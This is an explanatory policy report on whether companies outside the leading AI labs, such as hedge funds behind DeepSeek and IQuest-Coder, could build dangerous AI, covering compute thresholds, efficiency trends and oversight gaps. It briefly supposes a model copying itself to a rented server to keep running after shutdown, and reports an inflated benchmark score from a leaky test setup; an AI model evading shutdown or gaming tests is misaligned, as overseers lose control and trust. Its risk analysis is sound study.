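# Dangerous AI capabilities from developers outside the recognised frontier laboratories

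## Who counts as a frontier AI developer, and what would it mean for danger to arise elsewhere?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These are large models, trained on very broad data, that can write, program, reason and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, governments have aimed most of their rules on severe AI risks at these companies, which have also made voluntary promises. The reasoning is that the most capable models are the most likely to show abilities no one has seen before, so their developers should test them most rigorously.

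Trading firms, video platforms, game studios, robot makers and biology companies also train AI models, some on their own large computer clusters. The people who wrote the rules for frontier AI rarely had these companies in mind.

### Danger and the frontier

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could contribute to mass harm. In biology, a model would have one if it could coach a person with ordinary laboratory training past the mistakes that normally stop an amateur from growing a lethal virus. In cyber operations, such capabilities already exist. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies' safety practices, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, sometimes for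 under $50 a run. A system capable of dangerous manipulation could send political messages to millions of voters, observe which ones shift each voter's intentions and adjust the next message to suit. Humans could lose control of a model that can copy itself to a rented server and keep running after its operators switch it off.

Companies look for such abilities with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon. Companies differ in which abilities they look for. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework also covers manipulation.

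The word "frontier" fits this list of dangers imperfectly. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who helped run workshops on the subject in 2023, found people using it in two senses. Some meant models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a set that changes as the field advances. Others meant any model above a certain level of risk, however old. Toner and Fist thought the first sense was more workable for regulation, and it has largely prevailed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

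In the moving sense, a model can stop counting as frontier without becoming any less capable. For example, a model that can help a novice make a pathogen would no longer be frontier once better models had been in wide use for a year, but it could still provide that help. As the leading developers advance, more and more of the models behind theirs may be dangerous in the fixed sense. A company entering the field from another industry would most plausibly start behind the leaders too.

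### Training compute

Lawmakers wanted something they could count, and most settled on training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For language models, engineers use a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about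 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full rated speed. At that speed, one A100 could train the small model in less than a week, and a thousand would perform about 10^25 operations in a year. Real training runs fall well short of rated speed, so they need more chips or more time, though newer chips are faster.

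The approximation covers only the main training run. Developers then refine the model with further training, which the EU and California also count. Heim and Koessler advised against including it, partly because in 2024 it usually added only about 1% to the total.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26.

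### The lists in use

There is no single official list of frontier developers. The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but this leaves out any developer whose model the Commission does not know about. New York will come closer to having a list of developers. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, an online copy of the statute, each large frontier developer must file a statement with a state office giving its identity, trading names and addresses, and must renew it at least every two years. But the law takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. Even then, the office will start from what companies file, and some may not file.

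In the meantime, people rely on unofficial lists, which serve quite different purposes. The narrowest is the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, which still named six companies in October 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish its guidelines for handling their risks, and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

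The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, cover a wider range of companies. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen signatories, including Samsung, IBM, the Korean search company Naver and the Abu Dhabi firm G42. MLex (2025) reported four additions in February 2025: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. All twenty promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, were among those that had not, and the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from either in mid-2026.

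Many full signatories of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, are nowhere near the frontier, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb. They signed because two of the code's three chapters concern transparency and copyright, which matter to every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, plus xAI, which accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign.

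The fourth list comes from an evaluator, the Future of Life Institute, which graded nine companies for its July 2026 index. It chose them based on their standing on a public leaderboard of models and their continued investment in frontier systems, and it also wanted to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia. It left out Amazon and Microsoft, both Forum members, and graded Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which appear on none of the other three lists.

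Thirty-five companies are on at least one of the four lists, but only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are on all four. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, trains large language models but is on none of the lists.

The safety pledges of late 2026 did little to settle which companies count as frontier developers. Duball names six signatories of an accord with President Trump on 29 September (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed it, but neither company signed (Stan 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Six weeks later Microsoft signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that President Macron of France hosted, but Google and Meta did not (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). In December, Google and Microsoft both signed a set of British principles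 (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

| Company | Forum member | Seoul commitments | EU code | 2026 safety index | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
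| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| xAI | no | yes | one chapter | yes | yes | no |
| Mistral | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Cohere | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Nvidia | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Z.ai | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| DeepSeek | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

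A company's absence from these lists is weak evidence about how capable its models are. Companies join the Forum, the Seoul commitments and the code voluntarily, and the index depends heavily on a leaderboard of models that outsiders can try. A company that built a highly capable model and didn't disclose it would appear on none of these lists.

For practical purposes, a recognised frontier developer is one of the few companies that laws, commitments and evaluators routinely treat as building the most capable general models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI clearly qualify, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have a good claim. The Chinese companies and Mistral are borderline cases, since evaluators watch them closely but their commitments vary. An outside developer is any other organisation that builds AI systems. Companies whose main business isn't selling AI models are the harder cases, because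 nobody ranks their models and few people would think to ask about them.

### Four routes for an outside developer

An outside developer could obtain a dangerous system by training its own general-purpose model, building a specialised model, modifying someone else's model, or keeping a capable model for internal use. Each route raises the separate questions of whether such a company has the chips, data and staff to succeed, and whether anyone responsible for oversight would know. DeepSeek has signed almost no commitments, yet governments and researchers around the world study its models. Official testers are less help with companies that nobody is studying. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models before release by agreement with the developer, so they must first know about the developer and get its consent.

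Training a general-purpose model from scratch is the expensive route, because it takes a cluster of the size sketched above, or its modern equivalent, and people who know how to run it. A compute threshold applies in principle to any industry, so a trading firm whose model passed 10^26 operations would cross the same line as OpenAI, but it is unclear who would notice. The research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations by June 2025, but Rijo notes that these were publicly disclosed models. Heim and Koessler consider compute a useful measure partly because outside parties, such as cloud providers, can verify it. However, a company that uses its own data centre has no cloud provider to check its compute.

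A specialised model, built for one domain such as protein design or price prediction, falls outside most of these commitments and laws by definition. The Seoul commitments cover "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems", and the compute thresholds in law apply to general-purpose or foundation models. Toner and Fist raised this problem in 2023, arguing that an advanced version of a model like AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, could pose serious risks while looking nothing like a chatbot. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, concede that some low-compute models could also be dangerous and expect other regulation to deal with part of the problem. A dangerous specialised model may be cheap to build, and whether anyone knows about it depends on the regulators in its sector.

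Modification starts from a model that somebody else has paid to train. The easiest starting point is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company can train it further on private data, connect it to new tools or stop it from refusing harmful requests. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. If those estimates are right, a firm could start with a model well below a legal threshold and end with one that performs like a model above it, for a small fraction of the cost. The people who download a model are usually harder to identify than its original developer. New York's law also exempts companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency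 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Internal use means running a model only inside the company that built it. A model can do harm without any customers, for instance if it breaks into other companies' systems while pursuing a task or if staff misuse it. Some firms also have strong commercial reasons for secrecy. For example, a trading firm that sold access to its best model would give up its advantage. Oversight of internal use is patchy even at the best-known companies. The Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2026 that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York will require reports of critical safety incidents to state whether internal use was involved. However, the state will receive such a report only if someone inside the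 company recognises the incident and knows that the law applies.

One company can also combine these routes. A hedge fund might download an open-weight model, train it further on its own data and never let outsiders use the result. The fund would avoid the cost of the main training run, and a regulator would see very few signs of the work.

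## How much computing power does a dangerous capability take, and how fast is that falling?

When a model has a dangerous ability, the compute used to train it is an upper bound on what the ability requires. Another developer may later produce the same ability with less. Finding the minimum would be expensive, because someone would have to train smaller and smaller models and test each one until the ability disappeared. Most of the evidence therefore consists of upper bounds and estimates of how fast they are falling.

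### The compute behind the leading models

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in December and added that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the main run, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

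The California and New York thresholds are also 10^26 operations, so a company could in principle train a model close to the frontier without crossing either. However, "most" does not mean all, and the strongest models may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could well have done so, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and guessed that newer techniques make training about three times as efficient. On those numbers, matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations today. Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws, which is the clearest existing example of a dangerous capability, so the upper limit on the computing power needed for that capability may be well above 10^26 operations.

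Two models with similar main training runs can also differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but a worse score, 137 against 149. Kaplan attributes the differences to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The scores come from tests with varying set-ups, so small differences mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is large.

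A company that modifies a good open-weight model could make the same kind of gain. It would still need compute for reinforcement learning, which can itself be expensive, and tasks on which success is easy to check. A trading or security firm may have many such tasks.

### Training efficiency and the price of an answer

Two figures for the pace of change are in wide circulation: sixfold a year and 13-fold a year. They measure different things.

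The sixfold figure is for training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Few models have taken all the same tests, but enough of the tests overlap to link them. The researchers then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

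S = k ln F + b

S is a model's capability score and F is its training compute. The number k says how much extra compute helps, and b stands for the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the methods and data are the same and mainly the size differs, so any gain should come from compute. The average was k = 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. For a fixed score, the compute required therefore falls each year by a factor of

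e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The Llama 2 family alone gives about fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 family about 20-fold, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Other work doesn't narrow the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI, quotes estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

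The 13-fold figure is for using an existing model. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's measurements of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

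The price of using a model can fall even when training takes as much compute as before. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of data takes about 6ND operations, but producing a token takes only about 2N. If a developer halves the parameters and doubles the data, training takes the same compute and each answer takes half as much. Prices also fall because chips improve and sellers accept smaller margins. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these causes in data from April 2024 to November 2025, when prices fell five- to tenfold a year. To remove the effect of margins, it looked only at open-weight models, which many competing companies host. After also removing the effect of better hardware, it attributed the remaining fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

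The sixfold figure applies to a firm that wants to train its own model from scratch, and cheaper chips help a little more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in operations per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. Multiplying the two suggests that the cost of training to a fixed level falls nearly eightfold a year. The 13-fold figure matters more to a firm that rents a model or runs a downloaded one. A firm that wants secrecy can't benefit from all of that fall, because OpenAI offers its lowest prices only to customers who send it their questions.

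### From 10^26 to 10^24

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10^26 operations to train, and the compute required then falls by a factor of r each year. The requirement falls tenfold, to 10^25 operations, after ln 10 / ln r years. If r is 6, a tenfold fall takes about 15 months and a hundredfold fall takes about 31 months.

| Yearly fall in compute required | Where the rate comes from | 10^26 to 10^25 | 10^26 to 10^24 |
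|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Low end of the estimates that Barnett quotes | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 15 months | 31 months |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, counting only models with the best algorithms of their time | 13 months | 25 months |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho and colleagues' main estimate | 7 months | 14 months |

At full rated speed, 100 A100 chips would perform about 10^24 operations in a year. Many companies outside AI could afford enough chips for that.

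The example assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, although AI systems that help with research could speed it up. It also assumes that outside developers learn new methods as soon as the leaders do. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so the computing power that everyone else needs probably starts to fall later.

Another assumption is that efficiency improves equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues also assume this, because they lack the data to test it, and note that gains might be faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves only 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If many techniques are like that, the compute required will fall more slowly as it gets smaller, and 31 months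 is too short.

Ho and colleagues, however, left out distilled models, which learn partly from the output of a stronger model. An outside developer would have good reason to use distillation, because somebody else has already paid for much of the work. The score S is also an average over many skills, including a lot of mathematics and reasoning. A particular dangerous capability may need much less compute than the average suggests if a small model can specialise in it, or it may depend on data that no amount of compute can replace.

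### Followers catch up while leaders move ahead

More efficient methods help every developer who can use them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2024) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has, so those with the most compute can reach levels no one has reached before.

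The leading laboratories are also buying more computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that money goes on serving customers, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that individual training runs are smaller than the totals might imply.

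The scale that Ho and colleagues built gives a rough idea of how the two effects combine. The best models gained 0.55 points a year, and better algorithms alone would give a developer with a fixed amount of compute about 0.3 points. That developer would need about 22 months to match 12 months of the leaders' progress. It would fall further behind every year but would still eventually pass any fixed level of danger. Its distance behind the leaders matters for commercial competition, but safety depends on when it passes the dangerous level, and the leaders' progress beyond that level does not delay that date.

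### How many months behind?

Once someone publishes an open-weight model that is good enough, a company can download it instead of waiting for training to become cheap. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trail the leading models by a few months to a year. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates use different methods, so they are weak evidence that the lag has shrunk.

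The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Barnett gives their size as around a terabyte, so running one takes a small cluster of data-centre chips, far fewer than the 10,000 to 100,000 that may be needed to train a frontier model. A consumer graphics card holds a few tens of gigabytes. A model with 30 billion parameters fits on one if each parameter takes up four bits, for a total of 15 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on a single high-end gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

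All these figures predate 2026's models. They may also overstate how capable the trailing developers' models are, because benchmarks are public and developers can tune their models to do well on them. Gundlach and colleagues also found that, on their science benchmark, open-weight models offered the best value at low and mid-range prices, while closed models had the fewest errors.

The comparison also leaves out models the leaders have not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, points out that Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. An outside developer that seems three months behind the best public model could be much further behind the best existing model.

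### Harm from models that fit on a desktop

Some harms need very little compute. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), the RAND researcher Puri set out to estimate how little. Puri began with benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open-weight language models and looked at how large a model had to be to reach a given average score. The size required for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. That is a modest score, and even the best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%.

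The main part of the study concerns four kinds of harmful campaign: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, automated political posts, voice impersonation and fake sexual images. Puri based the size of each on a real case or a plausible scheme. The political campaign, for example, was modelled on one in which 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks. Puri then

- divided each campaign into steps, such as writing one message or producing one image;
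- measured the work that each kind of step required, by running small open-weight models on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017;
- added up the steps and divided by the time available, to see how fast a chip would have to be;
- repeated the calculation many times with different model sizes, message lengths and schedules, and widened the resulting range tenfold in both directions.

One V100 or one high-end Apple desktop chip could have handled nearly all the campaigns. Ten V100s would be enough for even the highest estimates, and Puri says they would cost thousands of dollars second-hand.

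A rough calculation supports this. Writing 50,000 to 100,000 short posts with a model of 2 to 30 billion parameters takes between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations, counting two operations per parameter for each token. One A100 running at full rated speed would take about half an hour to perform the upper number of operations, which is less than a hundred-millionth of 10^26.

Puri also estimated the compute for five ordinary workloads, to see whether a limit on compute could stop the campaigns without hurting businesses. They were object recognition in a self-driving car, protein-structure prediction, call-centre transcription, screening a company's email for fraud, and training a recommendation engine. The paper reports that all five need more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, but its own figures contradict this. It puts a day of call-centre transcription at 10^13 to 10^14 operations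 and a day of email screening at 10^14 to 10^15, both below the 10^16 that the smallest version of the political campaign would take. The email estimate is also too low, because 1,000 employees with 100 emails each and 100 tokens per email makes 10 million tokens, not the 800,000 given in the paper. Correcting this brings email screening up to about 10^16, which only just reaches the bottom of the range for the political campaign.

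The weaker conclusion, that harmful and ordinary uses overlap, still holds. Puri's estimates for protein prediction (10^17 to 10^18) and recommendation training (10^18 to 10^19) are at least as high as those for the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop a great deal of legitimate work.

The larger doubt is whether the campaigns would succeed. Puri measured the cost of producing the messages, and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out the schemes. There is some evidence that they are, from a study Puri cites in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages as persuasive as those of many larger models. But writing one persuasive message is much easier than swinging an election, and fraud and propaganda on this scale are far less severe than the mass harm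 that most frontier AI rules are meant to prevent. We can infer little from Puri's study about how much compute it would take to help someone make a biological weapon or attack a well-defended network.

It also includes only the compute for running a model, not the compute for training it. For small models, training compute can still stay below the legal thresholds. By the 6ND rule, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of the EU's threshold.

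### How much warning would the leaders give?

Pilz, Heim and Brown drew a partly reassuring conclusion from the performance effect. If the developers with the most compute usually reach new capabilities first, they will also meet new dangers first. They can test for these dangers and tell governments, which then have some time to prepare before the capability spreads. For instance, software companies could use a leading model with a new cyber capability to find and repair flaws before developers with less compute had anything comparable.

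How long the warning would last depends on the fastest way an outside developer could get the capability. In the example above, a firm limited to 10^25 operations would have to wait about 15 months before it could train its own model with the dangerous capability. If an open-weight model with the same capability came out after three months, the warning would last only three months.

For specialised models, there may be no warning. The leading companies mostly build general models, so they could easily miss a danger that first appears in a system for designing proteins or controlling drones. Whoever builds that system would encounter the danger first, and might not be looking for it.

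Internal use can shorten the warning even when a leading company is the first to develop a capability. The oldest of the three internal Anthropic models dates from August 2026, and Kaplan's charts came out in December. A model could therefore exist for about four months before the public saw how capable it was, which is longer than the average open-weight lag Epoch AI measured in 2025. Governments may hear sooner through private channels, but software companies, hospitals and laboratories might not.

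The lag could also shrink if the leaders slow down. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. A company outside such an agreement could keep going. If algorithms kept improving at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, a one-year pause by the leaders would let a developer with a fixed amount of compute make up about six months' worth of the leaders' recent progress. The developer would make up less if the pause also slowed research on algorithms, and more if the developer bought extra chips.

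## Could a trading firm build a frontier model?

One trading firm has already come close. DeepSeek, whose V3 model roughly matched the best American chatbots of 2024, grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative hedge fund. Quantitative funds trade on the predictions of statistical models rather than human judgement. High-Flyer had acquired the necessary chips for its own purposes years before it tried to build a chatbot.

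### From a trading cluster to DeepSeek

High-Flyer opened in 2015 and set up an AI company in 2019. Its first cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, had about 1,100 chips in 2020. Fire-Flyer 2, built in 2021, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s.

The engineers did not design the second cluster for large language models. Most popular models at the time had fewer than 1 billion parameters and fitted easily in one chip's memory, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, the team's own account of the machine (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024). Chips running such small models don't need very fast links to one another, so High-Flyer bought a cheaper version of the A100 and gave each eight-chip server one network card, where Nvidia's standard server has nine. Each chip ran at about 83% of the speed of Nvidia's version, but a server cost only 60% as much. The simpler network needed 122 switches instead of 1,320. The whole cluster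 cost about half as much as Nvidia's standard design.

Large language models changed the hardware requirements, because a model too big for one chip has to run across many chips that constantly exchange results. The engineers therefore added direct links between pairs of chips. In 2023 High-Flyer moved its work on language models into a separate company, DeepSeek, under the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The fund paid for everything. Liang told the journalist Lily Yu in July 2024 that the problem was the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China, and had never been money.

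DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Its developers published enough detail in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) for anyone to work out the training compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model: for each token, a routing step picks out a small part of the network, and only 37 billion parameters do any work. The training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule:

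C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

The published chip hours support the estimate. DeepSeek's main run took 2.664 million chip hours, or just under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Dividing the estimated operations by the chip hours gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. That is 35% of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for a large training run.

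All the stages of training would have cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. This well-known figure leaves out the earlier research and failed experiments, which another company would also have to pay for.

High-Flyer may have owned enough raw computing power for such a model three years earlier. At 40% of their rated speed, Fire-Flyer 2's 10,000 A100s could have performed 3.3 × 10^24 operations in about a month. In practice they would probably have taken longer, because mixture-of-experts models send a lot of data between chips and the cluster had limited network bandwidth. An and colleagues propose a different cluster design for these models, with several network cards in each server.

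V3's developers report that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard tests, though slightly worse than Sonnet on software engineering. In January 2025 DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 started from the same base model as V3. DeepSeek trained it by alternating between examples and reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's methods. An experimental version, R1-Zero, used reinforcement learning alone. R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic research. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months before R1's release.

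These results measure general ability, and matching GPT-4o in 2024 did not make a model dangerous. But they show that a hedge fund had enough money and engineers to build a model only months behind the leaders, and that its main training run was well below every compute threshold now in law.

### Who had noticed the cluster?

In May 2023, more than a year and a half before DeepSeek-V3, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a profile in the Chinese business press, called the fund a hidden AI giant. It cited a count by another outlet, Caijing Eleven, which found that at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. High-Flyer was one of them, alongside large technology companies such as Baidu. The profile also mentioned a common belief that training a large model from scratch took at least 10,000 A100 GPUs. A reader could have concluded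 from this that High-Flyer was able to train one.

Specialists abroad noticed DeepSeek's work in 2024. By July, when Yu's interview appeared, Jack Clark of Anthropic had praised DeepSeek's researchers, and an analyst at the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis had praised the paper on its V2 model. High-Flyer and DeepSeek had made their work easy to notice by publishing papers and releasing software.

Even so, outsiders did not know how many chips DeepSeek could use. According to the introduction to an English translation of Yu's interview, the company acknowledged having 10,000 A100s, but Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that it had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips. If all of those were as fast as an H100, they would have about 16 times the computing power of the 10,000 A100s. A regulator judging whether DeepSeek could cross a compute threshold would have reached opposite conclusions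 from the two figures.

### Ubiquant's coding model

A second Chinese fund released AI models a year after R1. Ubiquant, a Beijing group that manages more than $12 billion according to the industry body SBAI (2026), has an AI research division called IQuestLab. On 1 January 2026, IQuestLab released IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of open-weight models for writing software.

The models have 7, 14 or 40 billion parameters. One 40-billion version, called Loop, passes each token through the same layers twice, which adds computation without adding parameters. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained them. Coding models usually train on snapshots of code. The IQuest team also used each project's history, in examples that contained an earlier version of the code, the programmers' changes and the resulting version. They took the earlier versions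 from the middle of a project's life, when the code is fairly stable. The models then trained on records of AI agents at work, including the errors the agents encountered and how they recovered. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the models wrote programs and earned rewards when the programs passed automatic tests.

Yang and colleagues argue that project histories teach a model to plan better than snapshots do, though no outside study has tested this. They don't give the number of training tokens, which the 6ND rule requires to estimate compute, but they mention a "multi-million GPU-hour training effort". If the chips were H800s running as efficiently as DeepSeek's, each million hours would come to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, and the project would have needed more than 8 million hours to reach the EU's threshold.

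The headline result was 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and requests from open-source projects. A model solves a task if its changes make the project's failing tests pass. That score would have put a 40-billion-parameter model from a hedge fund ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9% and was then among the best coding models.

The score was too high because IQuestLab had run the test with outdated software images that still contained each project's later history, so the model could look up how human programmers had fixed the bug. Outside users noticed this in IQuestLab's published records of the model's attempts. The lab repeated the test in the official environment and got 76.2%, according to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), an anonymous technical review. Careful testers remove the later history in advance, as described on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page.

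| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder 40B-Loop-Instruct | 76.2% | 33.0% |
| IQuest-Coder 40B-Instruct | 70.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.1% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% |

All these scores come from Yang and colleagues. The corrected score is still impressive for a model of this size, and almost the same as GPT-5.1's. But the model did much worse on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests realistic command-line jobs such as configuring a server. IQuestLab's *IQuest Coder V1* (2026) page says that the models are limited at long tasks and at using tools over many steps. The technical report also shows signs of haste. It lists identical scores on three tests for two Loop models that had different final training, which looks like a copying error.

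The report's safety section covers only whether the models refuse harmful requests. The ordinary 40B-Instruct model gave the right response in about 68% of cases, and the version that reasons at length did so in 85%. Refusal rates don't measure whether a model could find a flaw in a bank's software. They also matter less for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. The 40-billion-parameter model fits on one high-end gaming card when compressed to four bits per parameter.

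IQuest-Coder was some way behind the frontier at its release and is further behind now. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard shows that the best score on the benchmark by May 2026 was 93.9%, from Claude Mythos. Ubiquant's achievement is closer to a good start-up's than to OpenAI's, but it needed only 38 named authors. The team also had help from other companies' frontier models, which it used to generate data for the later stages of training.

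### The computing power of Western trading firms

High-Flyer and Ubiquant worked under American export controls, but trading firms in New York and London can buy the newest chips, and at least one is buying on the scale of an AI company.

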